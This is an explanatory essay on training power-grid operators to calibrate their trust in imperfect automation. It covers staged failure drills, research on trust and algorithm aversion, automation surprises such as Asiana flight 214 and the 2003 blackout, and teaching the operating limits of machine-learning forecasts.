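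Grid trainers who have time to insert only one automation failure should probably make it a plausible wrong recommendation. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of first failure. Participants ran a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses far more than missing advice, which mainly made them slower. A likely reason is that people who get no advice know they have to work out the answer themselves.

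The grid also gives operators less feedback than AutoCAMS gives students. An AutoCAMS student who orders the wrong repair soon learns that the fault is still there. But suppose a grid operator follows an advisory to redispatch generation because the model predicts an overload on Line A, and the prediction is false because the model wrongly recorded a breaker as open. The predicted overload disappears from the screen, just as it would have if the prediction had been right. The operator has made a commission error but has every reason to think the advice was good, so wrong advice can build trust just as right advice can.

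These experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts. In the 88-student experiment, at most about two hours separated the early failure from the final one. The two students who erred despite an early failure had both seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, and no student who had seen only 5 erred. This could be an early sign that the benefit fades, or it could be chance. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that reliance habits usually form over months and years at work, and that they had to compress this into a few hours. The experiment with a one-week gap is closer to reality, but most operators will go much longer than a week between simulator sessions.

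These gaps are a reason to test the method on operators, but not to delay using it, because most operators would otherwise meet their first wrong recommendation on the live grid. van Paassen (2024) argues that simulator training with automation and equipment failures will still be needed when AI tools arrive in the workplace.

### A drill for grid operators

The experiments suggest how to build a drill in which the alarm and the recommendation fail separately. The example below is untested and uses invented figures.

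Before the drill, operators work through one predicted overload by hand, using the flows, limits and breaker positions. Operators who can't do this have no way to test an advisory they suspect is wrong. The AutoCAMS students also learned to diagnose faults by hand first.

The drill then runs for 90 minutes on a simulator with 20 advisories, of which 19 are sound. One is wrong, and at another point an alarm that should sound does not. Trainers add phone calls and outage requests so that operators are as busy as usual. Three of the advisories and the missing alarm look like this:

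| Event | What the tools show | What is true | Where the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alarm and recommendation | Line A would carry 530 MW if Line B failed, against a limit of 500. Redispatch would cut this to 490. | Both are correct. | The flows on both lines and the share that would shift |
| Missing alarm | Nothing. The alarm list is quiet. | Line D, which feeds a factory, carries 215 MW against a limit of 200. The alarm program has stalled. | The flow on the network diagram, and the time of the last alarm on the list |
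| Sound alarm, wrong recommendation | Line A would carry 530 MW if Line B failed. Opening a breaker would cut this to 470 and put 260 on Line C, which has a limit of 300. | The overload is real, but engineers cut Line C's limit to 240 that morning. | The day's list of changed limits |
| Sound alarm, similar recommendation | The same overload and the same breaker, with 260 MW on Line C. | Line C's limit really is 300, so the recommendation is good. | The day's list of changed limits |

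The wrong recommendation is hard to catch because the obvious check relies on the same outdated limit the tool used. An operator who runs the proposed breaker change through a power flow simulation will get 260 megawatts on Line C, and the simulation will compare that with the old limit of 300, so d in the checking rule is zero for this check. The day's list of changed limits exposes the error because the tool did not use it.

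The last row is there to stop operators from learning that they should reject any recommendation to open a breaker. An operator who accepts it after reading the list has done exactly what the operator who rejected the earlier one did. (The trainers would run the two events as separate scenarios, with a new list of limits for each.)

Operators can look at a value without taking it in, so they say the decisive values aloud before acting on any recommendation, for example, "Line C, 260 after the change, limit today 240." Someone who has only glanced at the list will struggle to do this. The AutoCAMS psychologists asked for such a report only after the decision, to find out what had gone wrong, so it is a guess that giving the report beforehand prevents errors. It takes a few seconds per recommendation, and trainers could drop it if it made no difference.

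Half the operators experience the missing alarm early and the wrong recommendation late, and the other half experience them in the opposite order. If the lesson applies only to the function that failed, as it did for the students, operators who have just missed the overload on Line D will be no better at catching the limit on Line C. Trainers can check whether this happens in their own control room, but they would need to pool results from several crews to draw a reliable conclusion.

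Immediately after the session, trainers tell each operator which advisories were wrong and what evidence would have shown the errors. They also explain that failures were far more frequent than in real operation, and give the real rate if the utility knows it. Otherwise, an operator could return to work believing that one advisory in 20 is wrong.

Besides the two failures, the score has to cover how often the operator looked at the network while the alarm list was quiet, what share of the necessary readings they opened for each recommendation, whether they reported the values correctly, and how many of the 19 sound advisories they accepted. An operator who catches both failures but rejects six sound advisories has become too distrustful of the automation and needs a different follow-up from one who accepted everything. A second session some months later, with a different cause behind each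 failure, would show whether the operators still check and whether they learned to check in general or only to look at Line C.

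## When training produces distrust of a reliable tool

Suppose a drill contains two failures and 19 sound advisories, and an operator catches both failures but also rejects six of the sound advisories. On the job, an operator who rejected sound advice that often could make more errors than one who accepted everything. Staged failures can teach operators to rely on a tool too little, and trainers who score only the failures caught won't notice.

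### Counting errors over 200 advisories

In another invented example, a tool gives 200 advisories, 10 of which are wrong. An operator who rejects an advisory has to decide alone, and those decisions are right 85% of the time. An operator who accepts every advisory makes 10 errors.

An operator who catches six of the ten wrong advisories still makes four errors by accepting the others. The operator gets 15% of cases wrong when deciding alone, so the six caught cases add about one more error. If the operator also rejects 20 sound advisories, those cases add three more, for a total of about eight.

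| What the operator does | Errors from accepting wrong advisories | Errors from deciding alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Catches 6, rejects 20 sound ones | 4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Catches 6, rejects 34 sound ones | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Catches 6, rejects 60 sound ones | 4 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Each catch prevents 0.85 of an error on average, and each wrong rejection adds 0.15. One catch therefore offsets about 5.7 wrong rejections, and six catches offset 34. The operator in the drill, who rejected six of 19 sound advisories, would reject 60 of 190 at the same rate. Even after catching all ten wrong advisories, that operator would make 10.5 errors, slightly more than someone who never questioned the tool.

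The more reliable the tool, the smaller the share of sound advisories an operator can reject before the losses cancel the benefit of catching wrong ones. In the example, that limit is about 18%. If only two of the 200 advisories were wrong and the operator still caught 60% of them, it would be about 3%.

Even 34 is probably too high, because it assumes that operators do as well on the advisories they reject as on any others. But people often reject advice because their own analysis gave a different answer, and if the advice was sound, that analysis is likely to be wrong. If operators got half of those decisions wrong, the break-even point would fall to about 10.

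### Why failures weigh more than successes

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published the first results from a study of how people react to faults in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or by hand, for 60 trials over three days, and rated their trust after every trial. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. In the first experiment of his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials.

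Lee also found that people's use of the automatic controllers depended on their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the controllers. A model that combined these two factors with each person's general leaning for or against automation explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use. This complicates the advice to teach manual diagnosis before a failure drill. Operators still need to learn this, but it may raise their confidence in themselves just before the staged failures lower their trust in the tool, and both changes would make them more likely to work by hand.

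Yang and colleagues measured how trust in an automated tool changes after each correct or wrong recommendation. Seventy-five people, averaging 23 years old, took a picture-recognition test. On each of 40 trials they chose a picture, saw an automated recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took nearly three successes to make up for one failure. Trust fell most when people had chosen correctly and a wrong recommendation led them to change their answer. It rose least when they had already chosen correctly, which suggests that skilled operators get little reason to value a tool that mostly confirms what they know.

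The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants were not told the rate. By the end, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 respectively. People had learned from experience roughly how good the aid was, so a drill with an unrealistic error rate can teach them the wrong one. In the AutoCAMS experiment on missed alarms, the aid failed on two of the ten training faults. An operator who expected the same 20% error rate from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would value the check on Line A's predicted overload at $640 instead of $160, and would do the check even in the storm, when it costs $500.

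Muir and Moray reported a harsher reaction in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), which also used a simulated process. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's performance, and operators rejected automation they distrusted in favour of manual control. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*, records one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and lists it as failed. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulated plant and tested it with 12 students and later with a group of engineering students. Faults had relatively small effects on trust, and later fault-free operation restored it. Other experiments support the general finding that failures lower trust more than successes raise it, but how far trust falls seems to depend on the task.

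### Abandoning the better forecaster

A fall in a trust rating is harmless if people go on using the tool. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested what people do when money depends on the choice. Across five studies, more than 2,300 participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked in airline passengers, and a statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Participants first saw how the model performed, how a person performed, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model or on a person, usually themselves.

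The model was more accurate every time. People's error was 15% to 29% higher than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90% to 97% higher on the airline task. Yet people who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 had seen the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not reliably reduce confidence in that person.

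People may distrust a reliable tool partly because they expected too much of it. In one study, participants who had not seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about six right. Expertise may not help. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew the subject relied less on a forecasting formula and did worse as a result.

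Participants in these studies had to accept or refuse all of the model's forecasts in advance. Operators can judge each advisory separately, which probably reduces aversion. In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Operators who can adjust a proposed redispatch may be less likely to reject it.

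Newer experiments with AI show that distrust can last. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right, using the confidence score it displayed. After 10 ordinary answers, one group received five wrong answers shown with high confidence, followed by 45 ordinary ones. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who saw no such run. The five errors clearly lowered bets for the rest of the game, but the drop after a single confident error could easily have been chance.

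The bets may have stayed low because the system's ordinary answers were still wrong about 30% of the time. People therefore never saw the long run of correct answers that restored trust ratings in AutoCAMS.

Some people undervalue a reliable tool even when they see few errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants also saw a summary of the results. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the tool kept its success rate, the chance was worth 45 cents to the group that saw one failure and 25 cents to the group that saw five, so the group that saw the fewest failures undervalued the tool most. However,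 participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so.

### False alarms among students and professionals

False alarms are the most common cause of disuse. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared automation that raised false alarms with automation that missed problems. Misses affected only how much people relied on the absence of an alarm, but false alarms also made them less ready to act when an alarm sounded. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for conflicting traffic while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less, but their tracking improved. Some apparent disuse is a sensible decision to attend to other tasks.

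Working professionals coped better with false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts warning working controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or to respond late, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup. The study compared facilities rather than assigning controllers to different alert systems, so other differences between facilities could be hiding an effect. But it is better evidence about certified operators than any student experiment, and it suggests that people tolerate many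 false alarms when they can see the underlying situation. A grid operator can see whether a line is overloaded but cannot check a forecast of tomorrow's demand in the same way.

### Staging failures without causing disuse

Trainers should state the tool's true failure rate both before and after the drill. People who haven't seen a tool at work can greatly overestimate it, as participants in one of the 2015 forecasting studies did. But stating the rate may not be enough. The people bidding for the diagram tool had seen a summary of its errors and still barely distinguished one failure in ten from five. Wickens, in the slide deck *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, notes that learning from experience is more robust than learning from description. A trainee who experiences failures at 20% and hears that the real rate is 1% will probably remember the 20%. Trainers could counter this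 by reviewing the tool's last 200 real advisories with the operators, so they see the long runs of correct advice as well as the errors.

Trainers should explain the cause of each staged failure. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made students rely on the aid more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

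Trust can recover without evidence that a tool has improved. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people watched a construction robot fail, and a sad face with an apology restored 38% to 44% of the trust they had lost. To be useful, an explanation therefore has to help operators predict when the failure will recur. If operators learn in the drill that "the tool used yesterday's limit for Line C", they know to be careful on days when limits change and have no reason to doubt the tool on other days. An explanation such as "the tool is sometimes wrong about breakers" would make them doubt every breaker recommendation.

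Trainers should follow each failure with a run of sound advisories. In Jieun Lee's pasteurisation plant, fault-free operation restored operators' trust, as did roughly 20 correct diagnoses in AutoCAMS. If a session ends on a failure, operators return to work when their trust is lowest. In the drill, half the operators receive the wrong recommendation late, so trainers should add sound advisories after it even if the session runs longer.

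Finally, trainers should score wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, each as a share of the chances to make that error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applies this method to teams answering questions with AI help. Teams that were wrong failed to adopt correct advice 3.9% of the time, while teams that were right adopted incorrect advice 1.7% of the time. When one of two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct advice 64.5% of the time. To score operators this way, trainers would have to ask them for a decision before showing them the advisory, at least in some cases.

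### When a missed failure costs more

A control room manager could object that these calculations treat all errors as equal, when missing one failure could cause an outage and a needless check takes a few minutes. The objection is partly right. If accepting a wrong advisory counted six times as much as rejecting a sound one, an operator who caught six of the ten wrong advisories could reject 35 of the 190 sound ones and still do slightly better than someone who accepted everything.

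But checking a sound advisory needlessly before accepting it only takes some time, whereas rejecting it is an error. High stakes are a reason to check more often, which the checking rule already allows for through L, but not a reason to reject advice without evidence that it is wrong.

Rejecting sound advice can also be the more dangerous error. Wrongly accepting advice to redispatch for Line A costs the company $4,000, but if the operator wrongly dismisses the warning and Line B then fails, Line A will carry 530 megawatts, above its limit of 500. Trainers should decide before the drill how much harm each error would do in that scenario, and weight the score accordingly. Ignoring a warning of a real overload would usually carry the heavier penalty.

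## Automation surprise and operators' understanding of automation logic

Operators whose trust in a tool is about right can still make mistakes because they misunderstand what it is doing, even when the software is working as its engineers intended. Reminding operators to check its advice does little to prevent these mistakes, because they don't know there is anything to check.

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) takes the term from a 1997 chapter that Woods and Sarter wrote with Billings. Users have usually misunderstood the automation well before the surprise. Woods and Sarter found that airline crews rarely noticed their misunderstanding from the displays. They noticed it when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly,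 for example by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which could leave them little time to recover.

Mode error is a common cause of automation surprise. A mode is a setting that changes what the same action or display means. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe mode error as acting in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. In one airliner, pilots entered a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost identical. A grid operator would make a mode error by reading a contingency result that is correct for a saved practice case as a result for the live grid.

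Automation can also change modes by itself. Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the selection switched the automation into a mode that left the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

Skitka's students showed automation bias when they followed wrong instructions even though the gauges beside them were correct. In a mode error, by contrast, the instruments and the automation may all be right, and the mistake is in the operator's mental model, the working picture of what a system does, why, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter conclude that automation surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

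### What experienced pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods tested mental models directly by having 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown such automated cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. The flight included events that pilots could handle only if they understood the flight management system, the computer that can steer the aircraft along a planned route.

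Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse with unusual events. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked how the pilots would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine power, is still pushing the thrust levers forward, so the levers will advance again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle, though three of them remembered it when asked directly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that people can recite but don't apply when a situation calls for them.

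Later, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that "cueing by absence" may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

Experience helped with some problems. None of the six newer pilots could say what the automation would do during an excessively steep climb, while five of the 14 experienced pilots could not. But normal flying rarely exposes gaps in pilots' understanding, because they can get by with a few methods they know well. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

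The participants were working pilots, which makes the study more relevant to system operators than most laboratory experiments. But it was small, its volunteers all flew one aircraft type, and it measured what pilots misunderstood without testing a better way to teach them.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of its 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, attributes the accident partly to the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control.

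The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The aircraft was too high, so he selected "flight level change" mode, intending to descend faster. That mode flies towards the altitude the crew has selected. The crew had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. His override switched the autothrottle to "hold" mode, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

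Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the NTSB's description of the autothrottle's five modes. Three of them mattered in this accident:

| Autothrottle mode | What the autothrottle does | What controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Moves the thrust levers to keep the selected speed | The autothrottle |
| Thrust | Sets the power needed for the climb or descent | The autopilot, by raising or lowering the nose |
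| Hold | Leaves the levers where they are | The autopilot if it is on, otherwise the pilot |

With the autopilot off and the autothrottle in hold, only the pilots could control the speed. It fell below the 137 knots they had selected and eventually reached 103. Cox, an investigator on the case, calculates in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and a pilot pushing the levers forward.

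The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle always kept the selected speed while it was on and would take over again once a pilot released the levers. He also expected it to apply full power if the aircraft became too slow, and believed this resembled a protection on the Airbus A320, which he had flown before. He said he was not confident in his understanding and needed to study more.

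Many of his colleagues shared the confusion. Investigators described a similar situation to four instructors and asked what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the levers back. One thought the levers would advance again when released, one did not know which mode would result, and two correctly answered "hold". A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 learned only in 2012 that hold mode gives no protection against low speed. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) quotes the NTSB's finding, based on human factors research, that "faulty mental models" of such complex systems are fairly common among pilots.

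Asiana's training helped create the false belief. The 777 has a feature that normally restores power when the speed falls too low, but it doesn't work when the autothrottle is in hold mode. Cox reports that the training slides left out this exception and that the simulator exercise showed only the feature working. One instructor had experienced the exception during approaches and taught it to his students, including the pilot flying. The pilot had probably heard the correct rule, then, but he still expected the autothrottle to add power. His knowledge may have been inert, like that of the pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle.

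The pilots' misunderstanding of the autothrottle was only part of the cause. It explains why they expected the speed to hold, but not why nobody checked it for so long. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Cox finds the lapse hard to understand, since the runway was in full view and the crew could have pushed the thrust levers forward whatever the autothrottle was doing. Even with a better mental model of the automation, the pilots would still have needed the habit of checking the speed.

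In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require better training on the Boeing 777's autothrottle modes and their logic, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked the FAA to convene experts to find out which methods best teach crews how automated systems work, which suggests that the board considered the question unsettled at the time.

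### The quiet alarm list in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across the Midwest, the Northeast and Ontario. The US regulator FERC (2010) estimates that it affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. The alarm program used by operators in Ohio had stopped without their noticing. An empty alarm list normally means that nothing needs attention, but a stopped program also produces one.

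This failure resembles the vanished glideslope indicator but is harder to notice. The pilots could in principle have seen that the indicator had gone, whereas an alarm list with no new entries looks normal. An operator who thinks the alarm program shows the state of the grid directly will assume that nothing is wrong, but one who thinks of it as a program that receives readings, compares them with thresholds and posts messages can also consider that one of those steps has failed.

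Operators can test that explanation if they know the usual rate of alarms. In a control room that receives 1,000 alarms a day, the average Choi and colleagues estimated for Texas, about seven arrive every ten minutes. If alarms came independently at a steady rate, only about one in 1,000 ten-minute intervals would be silent by chance (e⁻⁷ ≈ 0.001). Real alarms come in bursts, so long silences are more common, but a trainer can measure the usual gaps from the control room's logs. Operators would then know when a silence is long enough to justify checking that the program is running.

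The joint US-Canadian Task Force that investigated the blackout found that some operators and reliability coordinators had too little training in recognising and responding to emergencies, and that this contributed to their failure to declare one "while operator intervention was still possible". It wanted IT support staff, as well as operators, to learn to recognise abnormal automation. A support technician may know that a program has stopped while the operator sees only a screen without alarms, so correcting one person's mental model may not be enough. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts explanations based on an individual's thinking with those based on how people and automation make sense of events together.

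### Teaching how the software behaves

Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had to "rely on recipe training much more than anyone likes" because they had too little time for anything else. A recipe is a sequence of button presses for a standard task. Because recipes work in routine conditions, neither pilots nor trainers notice the gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation.

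Teaching the logic means explaining what a program uses, what makes it change, and how the change appears on the screen. For contingency analysis, a recipe might be "when the list flags a line, open the remedy screen". An operator taught the logic also knows that the program starts from the latest state estimate. In some systems, the list therefore stays unchanged if the estimator stops, and an operator who knows only the recipe will keep working from an old list.

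Trainers can test whether operators understand the automation by asking them to predict what it will display. Suppose Line A carries 380 megawatts, and the list warns that it would carry 530 if Line B failed. The trainer stops the estimator, takes Line B out of service, then pauses the simulator and asks what the screens will show. An operator who understands the logic will answer that the meter on Line A reads about 530, while the list still describes Line B's failure as something that might happen. On shift, the operator could recognise a stopped estimator by that contradiction.

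Asking operators to predict what the automation will do is a demanding test of their understanding. In Sarter and Woods's study, only five of the 20 pilots named both of the main mode indications that would appear during take-off. Sarter and Woods used the questions to measure understanding, so their study does not show that answering such questions improves it. Trainers can at least use the answers to decide what to teach next, and operators can learn from them what they didn't know.

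Trainers also need to find the situations most likely to mislead people. Rushby describes a way to do this by computer in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. An analyst writes down the automation and the operator's mental model as two sets of states, with rules for moving between them, and a program searches for sequences of events in which the two disagree. Each disagreement can become a simulator exercise or a reason to change the design. Asiana's simulator exercise missed such a disagreement because the rule it taught differed from the aircraft's actual rule only in hold mode, which the exercise never included.

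For the same reason, simulator events should vary. If the estimator always stops with an error message, operators will learn to look for the message. In other sessions, it should stop without a message, keep running on a wrong breaker position, or work correctly while something else goes wrong.

Trainers should not announce these events in advance. The three pilots who remembered to disconnect the autothrottle did so only when someone mentioned it, and Sarter and Woods warn that a question can prompt people to recall what they would not have thought of alone. Titling a session "state estimator failure" would prompt operators in the same way. Operators expect trouble in a simulator even without such a title, so some sessions should contain no failure. Prediction questions can also give hints, so trainers should ask them in separate exercises. Experienced operators need both kinds of practice,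 since Sarter and Woods found gaps in the knowledge of experienced pilots and recommended continuing training to expose them.

### Tools with no mode table

A learned demand forecast comes from a large number of learned weights rather than a short list of states and rules. Nobody can therefore write a table of its modes for operators to memorise, as they can for an autothrottle, and Rushby's method won't work on it directly.

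Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots can build adequate mental models of a system without knowing its engineering details, if they know how it interacts with its environment. By that standard, operators can have a useful mental model of a learned forecast without knowing its weights.

Part of that mental model can be exact, because the software around a learned model has states. ERCOT's two forecasting tools, for example, update every hour and add an extra model's forecast in some extreme weather. Operators can learn to tell which forecast they are looking at and when it last updated, and they can learn what the screen shows if an update fails. Trainers can teach and test this as they would the logic of an alarm program.

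Operators also need to know what information the model receives, because this can let them predict the size and direction of an error without tracing the calculation. Suppose a forecast uses temperature, the time of day and recent demand, and a factory that normally takes 150 megawatts is about to close for unplanned repairs. The model has no information about the repairs, so the operator can expect the forecast to be about 150 megawatts too high at first. The error should shrink as the recent readings begin to include the lower demand.

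Other errors come from how the model combines its inputs, and operators can know these only as tendencies. Trainers can test that knowledge with past cases. Suppose they show an operator the conditions on 20 afternoons and ask which forecasts missed by more than 1,000 megawatts. If five did, an operator who always answers "none" will be right 15 times out of 20 but will have shown no understanding of the tool. An operator who picks six afternoons, including four of the five misses, has noticed a real pattern in the tool's errors.

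If operators predict the forecast's errors no better than chance, the errors may follow no pattern that a person can see. Trainers should then teach the usual size of the errors and not invent a reason for them. An operator who believes a false explanation will rely on the forecast on the wrong days, as the Asiana pilot relied on the autothrottle when it was in hold mode.

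## Teaching the limits and known failures of a machine-learning tool

Trainers have to work out the limits of a machine-learning forecast from cases in which engineers compared its output with what then happened. These cases show the tool's operating envelope, the range of inputs and grid conditions in which it has performed acceptably. Trainers can then teach operators to recognise when the grid has moved outside that range.

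### What an operating envelope contains

The simplest part of an envelope is the range of conditions in the tool's data. For a demand forecast, these include the highest and lowest demand, the weather, the topology (which lines and plants were in service) and the quality of the telemetry (the readings that substations send in). Which condition matters most depends on the tool. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by an international association of power engineers, discusses five uses of AI in grid operation, including renewable energy forecasting, which depends mainly on the weather, and congestion management, which depends heavily on topology.

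Each input to a model can fall within the range of its training data while the combination does not appear in that data, so checking each range separately is not enough. Suppose the data include temperatures of −12 °C and demand of 6,000 megawatts, but never both at once, because heating pushes demand higher when it is that cold. An ice storm that cuts power to several hundred thousand homes can produce both at the same time.

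An operating envelope also needs to include the tool's error rate in each condition. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested an AI that detected traffic lights in blurred road photographs. They gave its users a card listing its accuracy as 78% on average, 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 86% on images with none, and 62% on images with one to four. A user who knew only the average would have relied on the AI too much on images with one to four traffic lights.

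Engineers need to know what the tool does outside the range of its training data. Some learned models, such as those built from decision trees, cannot forecast much beyond the highest demand in that data. If that peak was 11,000 megawatts, the forecast will stay near 11,000 on a record cold evening when demand reaches 12,000. Other models extend a trend and may overshoot. Engineers can test the tool with artificial inputs, such as a temperature five degrees below the record. Operators may then need only one sentence, such as "On a record cold day, this forecast will be too low."

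### Why a confidence interval can mislead

Many forecasts come with a confidence interval, such as "10,000 megawatts, plus or minus 300, nine times out of ten". A common way to set the interval is to find the band that contained 90% of the tool's past errors. The 90% is therefore an average over all the hours in the past data. If every error during a 16-hour storm exceeded 300 megawatts, the band would fail throughout the storm but could still cover 90% of the year's 8,760 hours, because the storm makes up only 0.18% of them.

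Some models widen the interval when their inputs look unusual. This helps only if the model receives an input that shows the problem. A model that gets only the temperature, the time and recent demand may treat an ice storm as an ordinary cold evening and give a narrow interval. Agreement between models can also mislead, because models trained on the same history can make the same mistake.

Confidence figures still help when they are accurate. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images. Those shown confidence figures that matched the model's accuracy did better than those shown figures that were always high. Operators should therefore use the interval inside the envelope, and outside it they should expect larger errors than the interval indicates.

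### From validation records to a lesson

This example turns a forecasting tool's records into a lesson. The grid and all the figures are invented. Demand on a winter evening is about 10,000 megawatts. The tool forecasts demand two hours ahead, updates every hour, and uses temperature, the time and recent demand. Engineers have a year of forecasts to compare with actual demand. The model must not have been trained on that year because, as Mozannar and colleagues warn, testing a model on its own training data can make it look better than it is.

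The trainers begin by splitting the errors by condition:

| Condition | Hours | Average size of error | Hours when the forecast was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer than −5 °C, no freezing rain | 8,420 | 130 MW | 4,200 |
| −5 °C or colder, no freezing rain | 300 | 260 MW | 145 |
| Freezing rain, under 200,000 customers without power | 24 | 200 MW | 13 |
| Freezing rain, 200,000 or more without power | 16 | 1,300 MW | 15 |
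| All hours | 8,760 | 137 MW | 4,373 |

They then look for weak regions, the conditions in which the tool does much worse than usual. On very cold days the errors are twice the usual size, but the forecast is too high about as often as it is too low, so operators can only learn to allow a wider margin. In the 16 storm hours, the errors are ten times the usual size and almost always in the same direction, so operators can correct for them.

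Software can search for weak regions when there are too many conditions to check by hand. The program that Mozannar and colleagues built looks for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors if they changed how they relied on the AI. It compares each group with what people already do, so it doesn't produce lessons on weaknesses they already allow for. But in its tests each group had to contain at least 1% of the data, and the 16 storm hours would have fallen far short of that. Trainers who use such a program will have to add rare, dangerous conditions themselves.

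Next, the trainers choose a cue that operators can see. Freezing rain appears on the weather display, but the forecast did well in 24 of the 40 hours when it fell. The number of customers without power is a better cue, if local utilities report it to the control room. Outages also explain the error, because the model receives no information about them and so forecasts demand from homes that have no electricity.

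The trainers should test the cue against counterexamples. Mozannar and colleagues automated this step, using a language model to describe each group of cases. A program then searched for a case outside the group that fitted the description and a case inside it that did not, and the language model rewrote the description. One group, for example, contained night-time photographs of highways without cars. The first description didn't mention that there were no cars, and the language model corrected it after the program found a photograph of a busy city street at night.

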